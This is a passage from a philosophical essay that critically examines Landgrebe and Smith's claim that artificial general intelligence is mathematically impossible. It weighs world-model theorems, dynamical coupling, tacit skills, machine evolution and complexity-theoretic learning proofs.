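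The principle therefore requires a model of how the disturbance changes over time, but not of its size or cause. Even that model is needed only when the error must fall to zero, so an owner who doesn't mind being 2 metres off course can leave out the sum.

These results concern narrow tasks, but an AGI would have to pursue many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study that case in *General Agents Contain World Models*. They assume an environment with finitely many states, where the agent can observe every state and reach any state from any other. They also assume that the probability of a given action leading from one state to another never changes. Given any goal of up to $n$ steps, the agent is assumed to have a chance of success at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance.

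Under these assumptions, they show how to recover the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose that pressing a button calls a lift promptly with probability 0.7. The agent can choose between two goals, to press the button 100 times and have the lift come promptly at most $k$ times, or to press it 100 times and have it come promptly more than $k$ times. A capable agent will choose the second goal when $k$ is low and the first when $k$ is high, and the switch will come at about 70. If $P$ is the true probability and $\hat{P}$ the recovered one, then

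$$|\hat{P}-P|\leq\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most about 0.24 when $n=11$ and about 0.07 when $n=101$. So agents that can handle longer goals must contain more accurate models. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that pursues only immediate goals does not need to contain such a model.

In an earlier paper, *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove that an agent that does nearly as well as possible under a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. The closer the agent comes to the best possible performance, the more accurate the model must be. But the theorem covers only changes to a fixed list of variables, and only decisions that don't affect those variables.

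These two theorems are the best support for the modelling requirement. Landgrebe and Smith could argue that general competence requires a model of the world and that nobody can have one, so general machines are impossible. But both theorems assume a world with a fixed set of possible states or variables. Landgrebe and Smith deny that the real world is like that, and if they are right, the theorems don't apply to it.

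Even if someone extended the theorems to an open world, they would require only as much accuracy as the agent's competence implies, and people's competence is far from perfect. The proofs also don't depend on what the agent is made of. If a person made the same choices, an observer could calculate the same probabilities from them. So if general competence requires a world model, generally competent people must have one, and it must be possible to have one.

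## Can a defender say that the limit binds machines but not brains?

Landgrebe and Smith can answer the examples of the waiter, the crow and the dragonfly without giving up their claims about models. They can say that brains don't cope by computing over models, so a limit on models doesn't affect brains, whereas a computer has only models to work with. In 2026 they wrote that although nobody can model non-ergodic processes mathematically, the human brain can produce "responses adequate to the situation without any preparation". In their book, they describe every computational AI as just a set of computable mathematical models that turn inputs into outputs.

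Put together, and slightly tidied up, the argument is:

- Nobody can have an adequate model of a complex system.
- A computer can respond adequately to a complex system only by computing over an adequate model of it.
- A brain can respond adequately in some other way.
- So people can cope with complex systems and computers can't.

The argument is valid, so if its premises are true, the proves-too-much objection fails at step 3, which assumes that whatever holds for machines holds for everything else. Anselm used the same defense when he denied that an island was like God. But a customer is as unpredictable to a waiter as to a robot, so if only the robot fails, the reason must be something that brains have and computers lack.

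"Without any preparation" can't be meant quite literally, since a waiter who deals well with a new emergency has decades of experience and a brain that evolved over millions of years. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean that he hasn't prepared for that particular emergency, which fits the definition of intelligence they take from Scheler. But programs also respond to inputs that nobody prepared them for, so the relevant question is whether their responses are good enough.

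The second premise is also less obvious than it looks. A computer has nothing but models in the sense that its program is a piece of mathematics, but that mathematics needn't describe the computer's surroundings. The autopilot that corrected half of the boat's error at each step was computing a function that contained no description of the wind. The impossibility premise limits descriptions of complex systems, not functions that respond to them. So the second premise is the modelling requirement applied only to computers, and a defender needs a reason for that restriction.

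Landgrebe and Smith say that brains are not machines "of any kind", in a footnote quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. Rapaport contrasts this with the work of the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who defines computation more broadly than Turing did. On Piccinini's definition, the brain does compute, and it is a machine or at least a mechanism. Whether we call the brain a machine therefore settles very little. A more useful approach is to imagine a robot with cameras, touch sensors and motors, whose program keeps adjusting to what the sensors register, and to ask what the robot would still lack. Landgrebe and Smith call their view a version of strict materialism, so whatever the robot lacks must be physical.

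### Coupling with the world

*Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* places Landgrebe and Smith in a tradition that includes the psychologist J. J. Gibson and the philosopher Tim van Gelder. According to this tradition, people cope because they and their surroundings continuously influence each other. Simon calls this dynamical coupling, which is supposed to be an alternative to computing over a model.

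Gibson held that the light reaching a moving animal already contains much of the information it needs. The psychologist David Lee gave a well-known example in 1976. Suppose a driver approaches a parked van of width $w$ at speed $v$, and the van is $z$ metres away. The van takes up an angle of about $\theta=w/z$ in the driver's view, and this angle grows at the rate $wv/z^2$. Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

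$$\frac{w/z}{wv/z^2}=\frac{z}{v}$$

which is the time left before a collision if the speed stays the same. A van 2 metres wide and 40 metres away takes up 0.05 radians. At 10 metres per second the angle grows by 0.0125 radians per second, so the driver has 4 seconds. The driver can respond to this ratio without knowing the van's width, its distance or the car's speed.

A robot can use the same ratio. Its program only has to measure the van's width in the camera image and how fast that width is growing. If this is how people avoid collisions without a detailed model of the road, robots can do the same.

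Van Gelder's main example, in a paper of 1995, was James Watt's governor. He compared it with an imaginary computational governor that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates how far to move the valve, moves it and starts again. Watt's device doesn't go through any of these steps. If its arms have length $l$ and hang at an angle $\phi$ from a spindle that turns at speed $s$, they obey

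$$\frac{d^2\phi}{dt^2}=s^2\cos\phi\sin\phi-\frac{g}{l}\sin\phi-r\frac{d\phi}{dt}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $r$ is friction. At a constant speed, the arms settle where $\cos\phi=g/(ls^2)$. With arms half a metre long and $g$ rounded to 10, they hang at about 37 degrees when the spindle turns at 5 radians per second and at about 56 degrees when it turns at 6. The angle sets the valve, the valve changes the speed, and the speed changes the angle, all at the same time.

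Even if van Gelder is right that minds are more like governors than like ordinary programs, dynamical coupling can't be what separates brains from machines, because the governor is itself a logic system by Landgrebe and Smith's standards. Simon points out that computers can also run many of the models inspired by the dynamical approach. One is the Hopfield network, a set of connected units that, given part of a pattern, settles into the nearest stored one.

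A defender could object that a computer acts in separate steps, while the governor and the brain act continuously. This often makes little difference. Suppose a device continuously removes its error at a rate of 100% per second, so that $e^{-1}\approx 0.368$ of the error is left after one second. A computer that makes ten corrections in that second, each removing a tenth of the remaining error, leaves $0.9^{10}\approx 0.349$. With a hundred corrections, each removing a hundredth, it leaves 0.366. Landgrebe and Smith can't rely on continuity anyway, because they also deny that analog computers, which work with continuous quantities, could be intelligent.

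As Simon describes their view, the brain's couplings are impossible to model well enough to reproduce on a computer. That may rule out copying a brain, but it gives no reason to think that a robot couldn't have couplings of its own.

### Perception, will and consciousness

Emanuele Martinelli, another contributor to the symposium, suggests that people and machines differ in how they access the world. Landgrebe and Smith agree. They say that people have immediate access to the world, above all through perception, and that this makes them flexible enough to deal with complex surroundings. An artificial agent has only mediated access, as clubs, nations and armies do.

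An army that learns of a river ahead from its scouts' reports is a good comparison for a program that learns about the world only from what people have written. It fits the robot less well, because a camera isn't a scout. Several physical steps come between the river and the robot's response, but the same is true of people, whose eyes turn light into nerve signals that several parts of the brain then process.

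Mediation could also mean that designers decide in advance what a machine can register. If a car's program must label everything on the road as a vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian, it may mislabel a sofa rolling down the road. That is a weakness of such a program, but a robot can also detect that something large is getting closer without classifying it. Human senses have built-in limits too. People can't see ultraviolet light, for example.

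Landgrebe and Smith themselves think the difference is more fundamental than perception. They criticise Martinelli for writing about the "intentional states" of machines, meaning states that are about something. They say machines have no such states because machines aren't conscious. If they are right, better sensors wouldn't give the robot intentional states.

Landgrebe and Smith had already considered a robot of this kind in *Why machines do not understand*, a reply to Anders Søgaard, who imagined a machine that uses a radio and a camera to learn what words refer to. They object that Søgaard assumes the machine has a will, and therefore consciousness. They say that machines will never have either, because nobody can model will or consciousness mathematically.

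Landgrebe and Smith argued in the same way about intentions in conversation, and here the reasoning is circular. The difference between brains and machines was supposed to explain why a limit on models is a problem only for machines, but they use that limit to establish the difference. Children acquire a will without anyone modelling one, so the lack of a model can't by itself rule out a will.

In the book, Landgrebe and Smith also make a separate argument about consciousness, which they take from the philosopher John Searle. A dollar bill is worth a dollar only because people treat it as money. Similarly, they argue, a computer seems to think only because people interpret what it does in mental terms, whereas human consciousness doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

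This argument doesn't depend on the impossibility premise, and it may be right about consciousness. But it doesn't apply to coping. If every observer disappeared, the dollar bill would lose its value, but a robot that stops before it hits a wall would still stop. The defender would have to show that coping as well as people do requires consciousness.

People can apparently cope with some things without consciously perceiving them. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and her colleagues described a man whose strokes had destroyed the main visual area on both sides of his brain. He was blind as far as he could tell, but he walked down a corridor full of obstacles without hitting them. His case shows that even though people normally see obstacles consciously, we can't infer that a machine must do so to avoid them. It doesn't show that an entirely unconscious being could cope with everything that people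 cope with, because he was conscious in other ways.

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger offers another reason to think that living things differ in kind from algorithms. He argues that organisms build and maintain themselves and can therefore set their own goals, while an algorithm gets its goals from outside. The robot in our example wouldn't grow its own arms or heal them. This difference is real, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone can model an organism.

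But a machine may not need its own goals to cope. A human waiter spends most of a shift on the restaurant's goals, and we judge how well he copes by how well he achieves them. Jaeger also argues that organisms face a world of ill-defined problems, while algorithms work only on well-defined ones. This is more relevant to coping, because a waiter has to handle ill-defined requests, such as a customer saying "surprise me". But a robot could face the same customer, and we can't tell how well it would respond just from knowing that someone else gave it its goals.

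### Skills nobody can put into words

Much of what people know shows up only in what they do. Most English speakers use one "th" sound in "this" and another in "thing" without knowing that there are two. Smith (2024) uses this example in *LLMs and practical knowledge* to explain practical knowledge, or "knowing how". He draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who described novice radiologists listening to an expert discuss X-ray images. At first they can't see what the expert is talking about, but they gradually learn to see it as they come to understand the expert's words. Polanyi concluded that such skills pass from master to pupil through personal contact and practice, because nobody can fully state the rules.

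The second edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book adds material on this subject. They summarised it in 2026, saying that practical intelligence works below the level of consciousness, dominates human behaviour and is the basis for more intellectual kinds of intelligence. They say that machines can't acquire it because no relevant training data could ever exist.

People can't write down everything they know how to do, but their skills can still leave data. A recording of someone talking contains both "th" sounds, whether or not the speaker has noticed them.

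Polanyi's own example of riding a bicycle is useful here. He pointed out that cyclists stay upright by following a rule they don't know. If a bicycle leans at an angle $\phi$ while travelling at speed $v$, the rider can balance the lean by steering along a curve of radius

$$\frac{v^2}{g\tan\phi}$$

At 5 metres per second and a lean of about 6 degrees, for which $\tan\phi=0.1$, the radius is about 25 metres. At twice the speed it is about 100 metres. Polanyi was right that cyclists don't calculate this and that learning the formula wouldn't keep a beginner upright. But a robot with a tilt sensor could apply the formula many times a second. It could also find a correction that works without the formula, by trying different ones and recording how soon it fell over. In 2011 the Japanese roboticist Masahiko Yamaguchi demonstrated a small humanoid robot that balanced on a bicycle by turning the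 handlebars.

Smith has harder tasks in mind. He borrows a list from the AI critic Gary Marcus that includes riding a mountain bike along forest trails and babysitting children in an unfamiliar home. He is right that texts leave out most of what these tasks require, such as how firmly to grip a wet plate. This is a good reason to doubt that a program could learn to wait tables by reading, but a weaker reason to doubt that a robot could learn, because the robot can measure its own grip and detect when a plate slips.

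Smith thinks machines will fail at the tasks he lists because a machine "would have to predict how complex systems will behave", which he says is impossible. But babysitters can't predict what children will do either. Smith describes how people manage without such predictions, then assumes that a machine couldn't. So he explains the difference between people and machines by saying that machines need predictions, when that difference was supposed to show why machines need them.

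Practical knowledge is also hard to reconcile with the appeal to consciousness. If most human coping depends on abilities that work unconsciously, consciousness can't be directly responsible for most of it. A defender could say that only conscious beings can develop these abilities in the first place, but that claim would need an argument too.

### Can a program model only a logic system?

One short passage in the book would establish the difference between brains and computers without any appeal to perception or consciousness. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* quotes it from page 116. Its steps are roughly these:

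1. Every computable model is equivalent to an algorithm made by combining a few basic functions, such as adding one to a number.
2. Any such combination is a model of a logic system, even if someone uses it to approximate a complex system.
3. When a computer runs the model, the run is a process in the computer, which is a logic system.
4. This process isn't part of the complex system that the model approximates.

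Landgrebe and Smith take this to show that no program can adequately model a complex system. Simon replies that they have confused two kinds of model. A concrete model, such as a toy boat in a tank, represents something by physically resembling it, but a mathematical or computational model doesn't have to. When a computer simulates a storm, the run is a process in a logic system and isn't part of any storm (steps 3 and 4), but it can still be a model of one. Similarly, the sentence "The soup is boiling" is about soup even though its letters don't boil.

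So steps 3 and 4 are true but don't support step 2. The simplicity of the basic functions isn't an argument for step 2, because people can describe very complicated things by combining simple parts.

Simon's other reply, that the argument proves too much, uses the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and all other cells are dead at the next step. One pattern of only five live cells takes 1,103 steps to settle down. On an unlimited grid, no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. Simon thinks a computer running such a program already contains something complex enough to be a counterexample.

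He considers whether Landgrebe and Smith could rescue the argument by requiring that an adequate and synoptic model let people predict a system without running a complete simulation of it. Many complex systems would then have no such model. But some programs wouldn't have one either, so complex systems could exist inside computers.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that a logic system can produce output resembling that of a complex system without becoming complex itself. Their example is Penrose tilings, patterns that never repeat regularly although simple rules generate them. They say the same about ChatGPT, whose output resembles that of human intelligence to some extent. Their reason is that nobody can build a mathematical model of a complex system.

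They are right that resemblance doesn't prove complexity, and a Penrose tiling isn't alive. But their reason is the impossibility premise, which the page 116 argument was supposed to support. They also don't address whether the Game of Life is complex in its own right. By their own definition, AGI only has to cope about as well as people do. If a robot's behaviour resembled a good waiter's closely enough in enough situations, the robot would cope, whether or not it was complex.

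Simon argues that emulating human intelligence doesn't require matching any particular person's choices, just as a computer can generate a typical hurricane without predicting the exact path of any real one. An AGI would only have to be another example of human-level intelligence, and it could differ noticeably from all human examples. He compares it to the drum machines of the 1980s, which couldn't reproduce the fine timing of human drummers but still made music. The analogy shows that failing to reproduce a brain's complexity isn't the same as failing to produce intelligence, though Simon accepts that it doesn't show that anyone can build an AGI.

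Walid Saba, who reviewed the book in 2022, objects that engineers can build things whose behaviour they can't model. LISP programs can rewrite themselves while running, and no general method predicts what all such programs will do. Landgrebe and Smith's own example of mathematical impossibility, the halting problem, is also about programs. Strictly, the proof applies to computers with unlimited memory, but predicting what a real computer will do can also be too slow to be practical. So a computer's behaviour over a million steps may be unpredictable even if each step is perfectly predictable.

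The page 116 argument is also hard to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 statement that a complex system's behaviour might be computable if someone knew its dynamics. A computable model could then represent a complex system, which step 2 rules out. The 2026 position is more plausible, but it makes the obstacle a lack of knowledge rather than a limit on what programs can represent.

### Is a computer a complex system?

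The argument assumes that computers are logic systems. But Landgrebe and Smith say that a system is complex if it has even one of their seven properties. The table applies this rule to an ordinary computer that is switched on and connected to a network. Landgrebe and Smith don't carry out this test, so it is a reconstruction, although Simon has made a similar point about particular programs.

| Property | Does a running, networked computer have it? |
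|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | Arguably. Devices join and leave the network, and users install new kinds of software. |
| Element-dependent interactions | Yes. A processor, a memory chip and a router affect one another in different ways. |
| Force overlay | Mostly not. Electromagnetism does nearly all the work, though radioactive decay can occasionally flip a stored bit. |
| Non-ergodicity | Sometimes. A program that learns from its users may behave differently for years because of who used it first. |
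| Drivenness | Yes. It needs a constant supply of electricity. |
| Context-dependence | Arguably. What it does depends on what other machines send it. |
| Chaos | Sometimes. Changing one digit of an input can change the whole output. |

Under the official rule, drivenness alone is enough to make a system complex. But if a computer is a complex system, the impossibility premise implies that nobody can model it well enough to engineer it, and engineers plainly do.

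In his review of the book, Simon (2023) argues that some digital systems may have all seven properties, including the Game of Life, if we look for the properties inside the simulation, and neural networks during training. A network's settings keep changing as it trains, it can get stuck in one region of possible settings, and tiny differences can lead to different results. The claim about training is fairly persuasive for several of the properties. His argument is less persuasive for force overlay, since it isn't obvious what would count as a physical force inside the Game of Life. But Simon doesn't need to show that a system has all seven properties, because Landgrebe and Smith require only one.

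The most likely reply is the one Landgrebe and Smith have already given about drivenness, that it doesn't matter for a machine's main function. In 2021 they applied the same idea to a steam engine, which they count as a logic system if we consider only how it does its job, and as a complex system if we also consider how energy dissipates in its boiler. Smith also lists phones and cars among the systems that aren't complex.

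A defender could strengthen this reply by pointing out that computers are physically messy, but engineers design digital circuits so that small disturbances don't affect the calculation. For example, a circuit might treat every voltage above some threshold as a 1, so a slightly warmer chip still gives the same answer.

This is a good reply, but if only the properties that affect a computer's main function count, the same must be true of the brain. When Rapaport asked what turbulence had to do with cognition, Landgrebe and Smith replied that the brain's blood vessels are full of turbulence and that its electric currents behave similarly. But blood supply might matter to thinking only as a power supply matters to a computer. The brain will stop working properly without it, but the details of the flow might make no difference to what a person decides.

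Nobody knows in detail how much of the brain's physical complexity affects thought. Simon says both circuits and neurons sometimes misfire, and asks whether the rest is noise or "the god of intelligence is hiding in those gaps". He also cites evidence that activity in the cortex may be chaotic or weakly chaotic in some cases. Landgrebe and Smith have found something important if small differences in that activity help people think, but if the brain mostly works by keeping such differences under control, it is more like a computer than they believe.

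Even if the brain's complexity affects thought, it can't explain by itself why people think well. Simon points out that a hurricane is also complex and chaotic, yet it doesn't last long. Soup heated on a stove is a driven system, but it doesn't think. Brains must be organised in a way that makes their complexity useful, and an explanation of how people cope has to describe that organisation. Simon thinks the best explanation is that parts of the brain came to work together as parts of a computer do. He hasn't proved this, and the lack of a better explanation is only modest evidence for it. But a defender who rejects it can't just offer complexity as the explanation instead.

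### Does the reply beg the question?

A defender is entitled to deny that brains and machines are alike. The critic's step 3 is also an assumption, since nobody has proved that the brain works by computation. So saying that brains have something machines lack doesn't by itself beg the question.

A defender begs the question if the only evidence for the difference is that nobody can model a will, or that a machine would have to predict things people don't predict. The arguments about observers and self-maintaining organisms avoid this problem, but a defender must still link the difference they describe to the ability to cope. These arguments also don't depend on the mathematics of complex systems. If one of them succeeded, it would show that machines can't do what people do even in surroundings simple enough to predict.

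The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose did try to prove such a difference directly, by identifying something that people can do and no computer could. They argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that people can recognise mathematical truths that a given formal system can't prove, and therefore aren't equivalent to any such system. Many philosophers doubt that people have this ability for every such system. Simon adds that even if people did, they might still use computation to deal with the weather and one another.

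Landgrebe and Smith haven't identified a difference that would make the limit bind machines but not brains. They accept that a complex system's dynamics would be computable if someone knew them, so they allow that a computer with the right program could calculate what a brain will do. Since they are materialists, they can't say that the brain adds something non-physical that the calculation would leave out. On this view, a robot fails where a waiter succeeds because nobody can find the right program for the robot, not because the robot runs on a program.

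## Can a defender say that machines must be designed and brains were not?

If a robot waiter fails only because nobody can find the right program for it, a defender has to explain why nobody can. One explanation is that someone would have to design the robot, whereas nobody designed the human waiter. Landgrebe and Smith hold that engineering needs a predictive model. If so, the robot's engineers would need a model of the robot, even if the robot could cope without a model of its customers. A robot as intelligent as a person would have to reproduce the behaviour of a complex system, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that nobody can model such a system.

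The simple form of the objection doesn't defeat this defence. People, crows and dragonflies show that something can cope with complex surroundings without a full model of them, but not that anyone could design such a thing. A defender can therefore give up the modelling requirement and keep the impossibility premise.

The defence then depends on A2, that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system, and on B1, that emulation needs a predictive model. It is hard to find one meaning of "emulation" that makes both plausible. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport uses "simulate" for producing the same behaviour by any method and "emulate" for producing it in the same way, for example with the same algorithm. In this strict sense B1 is reasonable, because engineers who want to reproduce a brain's inner workings have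 to know what they are. But A2 then excludes every machine that would do a person's job by a different method. Landgrebe and Smith's own definition mentions only reproducing behaviour. If any imitation counts, A2 is easier to accept but B1 is false, since a mynah bird can imitate a telephone without a model of one. (Rapaport himself thinks their definition is closer to the strict sense.)

### What does an engineer have to predict?

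In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its engineers couldn't work out its moves themselves. If they could, they could have played as well as it did. But they could predict from test games that it would usually win, which was what they needed to know.

Suppose a robot waiter handles 1,000 randomly chosen orders without a serious mistake. If it made serious mistakes with 0.3% of orders, the chance of such a record would be only $0.997^{1000}\approx 0.05$. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.3%, even if they don't know how the robot works. Landgrebe and Smith can correctly object that this holds only if later orders resemble the tested ones. But a restaurant takes the same risk when it hires a person after a trial shift, and it has no model of the person's brain either.

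People also built impressive structures before they had the mathematics to predict how those structures would behave. Landgrebe and Smith say that humans are responsible for the output of machine learning just as they were responsible for building Cologne Cathedral. Masons began that cathedral in 1248 and finished its choir in 1322, more than three centuries before Newton published his laws of motion. They relied on experience and geometrical rules of thumb. This was risky, and part of the choir of Beauvais Cathedral collapsed in 1284, but the choir at Cologne is still standing. A predictive mathematical model therefore can't be necessary for all engineering, though a cathedral is far simpler than a brain.

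### Children and evolution

Evolution produced brains without a model of anything, and parents produce children without knowing how a brain works. If producing an intelligent being required a predictive model of it, there would be no people. This is the proves-too-much objection applied to making complex systems instead of coping with them.

Landgrebe and Smith accept these examples. They ask whether people can create intelligence without mathematics, answer "Certainly", and mention conceiving children as one way. So they agree that intelligence can arise without a model, and B1 has to be a claim about engineering only.

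Parents are a weak counterexample to that claim, because they pass on living cells that already contain what a brain needs to grow. Evolution is a better counterexample because it began without any brains. But it took billions of years and enormous numbers of organisms, and Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone could imitate it without a mathematical model of how it works.

Dog breeding shows that people can direct an evolutionary process without a mathematical model of the process or its product. Shepherds who wanted dogs to herd sheep bred from the dogs that herded best, for centuries before anyone knew about genes. They could recognise the behaviour they wanted, and they had a supply of puppies that differed from one another. Their dogs descended from wolves, which were already intelligent, so the example doesn't show that anyone could breed intelligence from nothing.

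### Can machines evolve?

Landgrebe and Smith's main answer is that machines can't evolve at all, because engineers build them from a model with a constant phase space. A system's phase space is the set of states it can be in. A light switch has two states. A computer memory of 1,000 bits has $2^{1000}\approx 10^{301}$ states, but that set never changes. They say organisms have no fixed phase space.

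Whether a phase space is fixed depends on how one describes the system. New kinds of program can appear in a memory whose possible states stay the same, just as new kinds of animal can appear even though all animals consist of the same kinds of atom. If a physicist described the Earth and Sun as one isolated collection of particles, its phase space would stay the same throughout the evolution of life. So a fixed phase space at the lowest level doesn't prevent evolution at a higher level.

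The argument also treats a feature of the engineers' model as a feature of the machine. Barnacles grow on a ship even though its plans don't include them. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported using an evolutionary program to look for a circuit that would generate a regular oscillation. The program varied the connections between real transistors and kept the arrangements that produced the best output. One successful circuit turned out to be a radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers and amplified them. A crude radio is far simpler than an animal, but this artificial system acquired a new way of interacting with its surroundings that nobody had planned or modeled.

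Landgrebe and Smith also say that a machine always remains a machine, and on their view all machines are logic systems. This conflicts with their example of the nuclear reactor, which they say becomes a complex system when it gets out of control.

In *What is a machine?*, Schulz and Hastings agree that nobody can engineer a complete emulation of the brain, but they think people might create something that evolves intelligence by itself. They imagine an ancient civilisation of inorganic beings whose engineers make simple bacteria that can reproduce. Some reach Earth in frozen matter and evolve into humans. Schulz and Hastings call the story highly improbable, but argue that if such a thing is possible at all, Landgrebe and Smith haven't shown that AGI is impossible.

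The story doesn't prove that it is possible, because Landgrebe and Smith would deny that any engineer could design the first bacterium. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, they say that engineering life would require models good enough to re-create every part an organism needs to survive and reproduce. They conclude that the attempt would fail at the first step, because these parts are complex systems too. Rapaport replies that even if nobody can fully model life, it doesn't follow that engineering life requires a full model.

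Work on bacteria gives each side some support. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium with a synthetic genome of only 473 genes. Their first design, based largely on existing biological knowledge, didn't produce a living cell. They succeeded after disrupting genes to see which ones the cells could do without, and they still didn't know what 149 of the remaining genes did. So their models weren't good enough, as Landgrebe and Smith would expect, but trial and error made up for it. The researchers adapted a natural genome and put it into an existing cell, so they didn't create life from scratch.

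In 2023 another team reported that a version of this bacterium had evolved in the laboratory. Removing so many genes had more than halved its fitness, but it recovered the loss over 2,000 generations. Landgrebe and Smith could reasonably reply that the bacterium is an organism and not a machine. But if anything that evolves stops counting as a machine, then "machines can't evolve" is true by definition, and its truth wouldn't prevent people from making something artificial that later became intelligent. Schulz and Hastings avoid this problem by defining an evolutionary machine as one that descends from other machines through replication, mutation and survival. On their definition, humans would be machines if the story about the inorganic engineers were true.

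### Designing by trial and error

Landgrebe has said that designing deep neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, is "like alchemy". Engineers choose training data and an arrangement of the network by rough rules, and keep trying different ones until something works. His example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting how proteins fold. He and Smith admire it but point out that it does worse on proteins from families in which no structure is known.

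Alchemists had no good theory of chemistry, so anyone who makes the comparison seems to concede that engineers can build useful devices even when they can't predict which designs will work. AlphaFold's designers chose its general structure and training procedure. Training then set millions of numbers inside it that no person could have chosen.

A defender can answer that the model here is the network itself. In a note to their book, Landgrebe and Smith call a neural network an "implicit mathematical model" that an optimisation procedure generates from training data. This keeps B1 true but makes it much easier to satisfy, because engineers can build a device that finds a model instead of needing one before they start. The impossibility premise would then have to imply that no such device could ever find a model good enough for AGI.

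Landgrebe and Smith made roughly this claim in 2026. They said that people can't create mathematics that models complex systems as wholes, either explicitly or with optimisation procedures that produce huge implicit models. But the difficulty of designing a brain is not evidence that optimisation can't produce such a model, because optimisation is useful precisely when nobody knows how to write down the solution.

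### The equations and the starting state

Some critics of Landgrebe and Smith appeal to physics instead of machine learning. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, an idea now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. Since the brain is a finite physical system, these critics conclude that a suitable computer could simulate it. In quantum mechanics, an isolated system that starts in state $\psi(0)$ will at time $t$ be in the state

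$$\psi(t)=e^{-iHt/\hbar}\psi(0)$$

where $H$ describes the system's energy, including the interactions between its parts, and $\hbar$ is a constant of nature. Someone who knew $H$ and $\psi(0)$ would only have to do the calculation.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture that modern physics doesn't support. Their more important reply is that nobody can obtain $H$ and $\psi(0)$ for a brain, even if someone who had them could do the calculation. This second reply answers the critics well, and Landgrebe and Smith could have strengthened it by adding that nobody can discover the unknown quantum state of a single object by measuring it, because a measurement reveals only some of the information and usually disturbs the rest. So Deutsch's principle doesn't give engineers a way to build an AGI.

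But $\psi(0)$ is the state of one particular brain at one moment, and Simon argues that an AGI only has to be another example of human-level intelligence. He adds in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* that an individual artificial neural network is also hard to copy without knowing its exact settings, because one slightly stronger connection could change a few decisions and eventually lead to very different behaviour. That difficulty doesn't imply that it is impossible to build another network of the same kind.

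Learning doesn't require the equations or the starting state either. During training, a network makes predictions about examples, and the training procedure adjusts its settings to reduce the errors. AlphaFold was trained this way, and it predicts the shapes of many proteins without anyone specifying their quantum states.

Landgrebe and Smith also doubt that non-ergodic processes provide a stable function for a network to learn. The right reply to "Shall we go?", for example, may be different tomorrow. But a fixed rule can produce changing responses. The crow in the car park changes its expectation after every visit, always by the rule $V+a(r-V)$. Similarly, a network could learn a fixed function of everything that has happened so far, rather than of the latest remark alone. Nobody has shown that such a function would be good enough for AGI, but changes in the right response don't rule that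 out.

### Unobtainable or impossible?

Landgrebe and Smith now speak of the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models, but they still call AGI mathematically impossible. Those are different claims, because their book's definition of mathematical impossibility excludes obstacles that come from "shortcomings in the data or hardware or software or human brains". A missing starting state is a shortcoming in the data. In their reply to the symposium, they say that the limit on modelling comes from the foundations of people's mathematical skills, which are almost certainly biological. That would be a shortcoming of human brains. So by their own definition, neither obstacle makes AGI mathematically impossible.

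Rapaport makes a related distinction between an "epistemic cannot", meaning that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems, and a "logical cannot", meaning that no method could ever exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second, citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who they say ruled out the necessary advance in mathematics. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it.

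Some things are impossible in practice even though no theorem forbids them, such as listing the position of every grain of sand on Earth. Landgrebe and Smith could make a similar claim about AGI, and it would still be important if true. But they would have to show that every practical route to AGI needs something unobtainable, and training doesn't need $H$ or $\psi(0)$.

### Is it too hard to learn?

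In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues regard the idea that human cognition is a form of computation as useful for cognitive science. So, unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they allow that a program for human-like behaviour may exist. But they try to prove that finding it by training on examples is intractable, meaning that the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could solve large cases.

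Guerzhoy (a computer scientist at the University of Toronto) sets out their proof before criticising it. An imaginary engineer can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution $D$ of situations paired with human behaviour. She has to find a program $A$, no longer than some given length, for which

$$\Pr_{s\sim D_n}[A(s)\in B_s]\geq\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n)$$

$n$ measures the size of the problem, $B$ is the set of possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains those that suit situation $s$. If 5 out of 100 behaviours are suitable, random guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and the program only has to beat that by the small margin $\epsilon(n)$. An AGI would have to do far more, so if even this were intractable, learning an AGI from such examples would be intractable too.

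The proof relies on another problem that computer scientists believe to be intractable. Someone receives examples of yes-or-no questions with their answers, and is promised that either some short program always gives the right answer or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which is true. If the engineer had a method that could learn from any examples, she could run it on these and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program did well, she would know that the first case was true. So her method would solve a problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

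Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, answers with his own proves-too-much objection. The proof would work equally well if the examples were labeled photographs from ImageNet, a well-known image collection. It would then show that no program could feasibly learn to classify the photographs, but programs have learned to do so. It would even apply to learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

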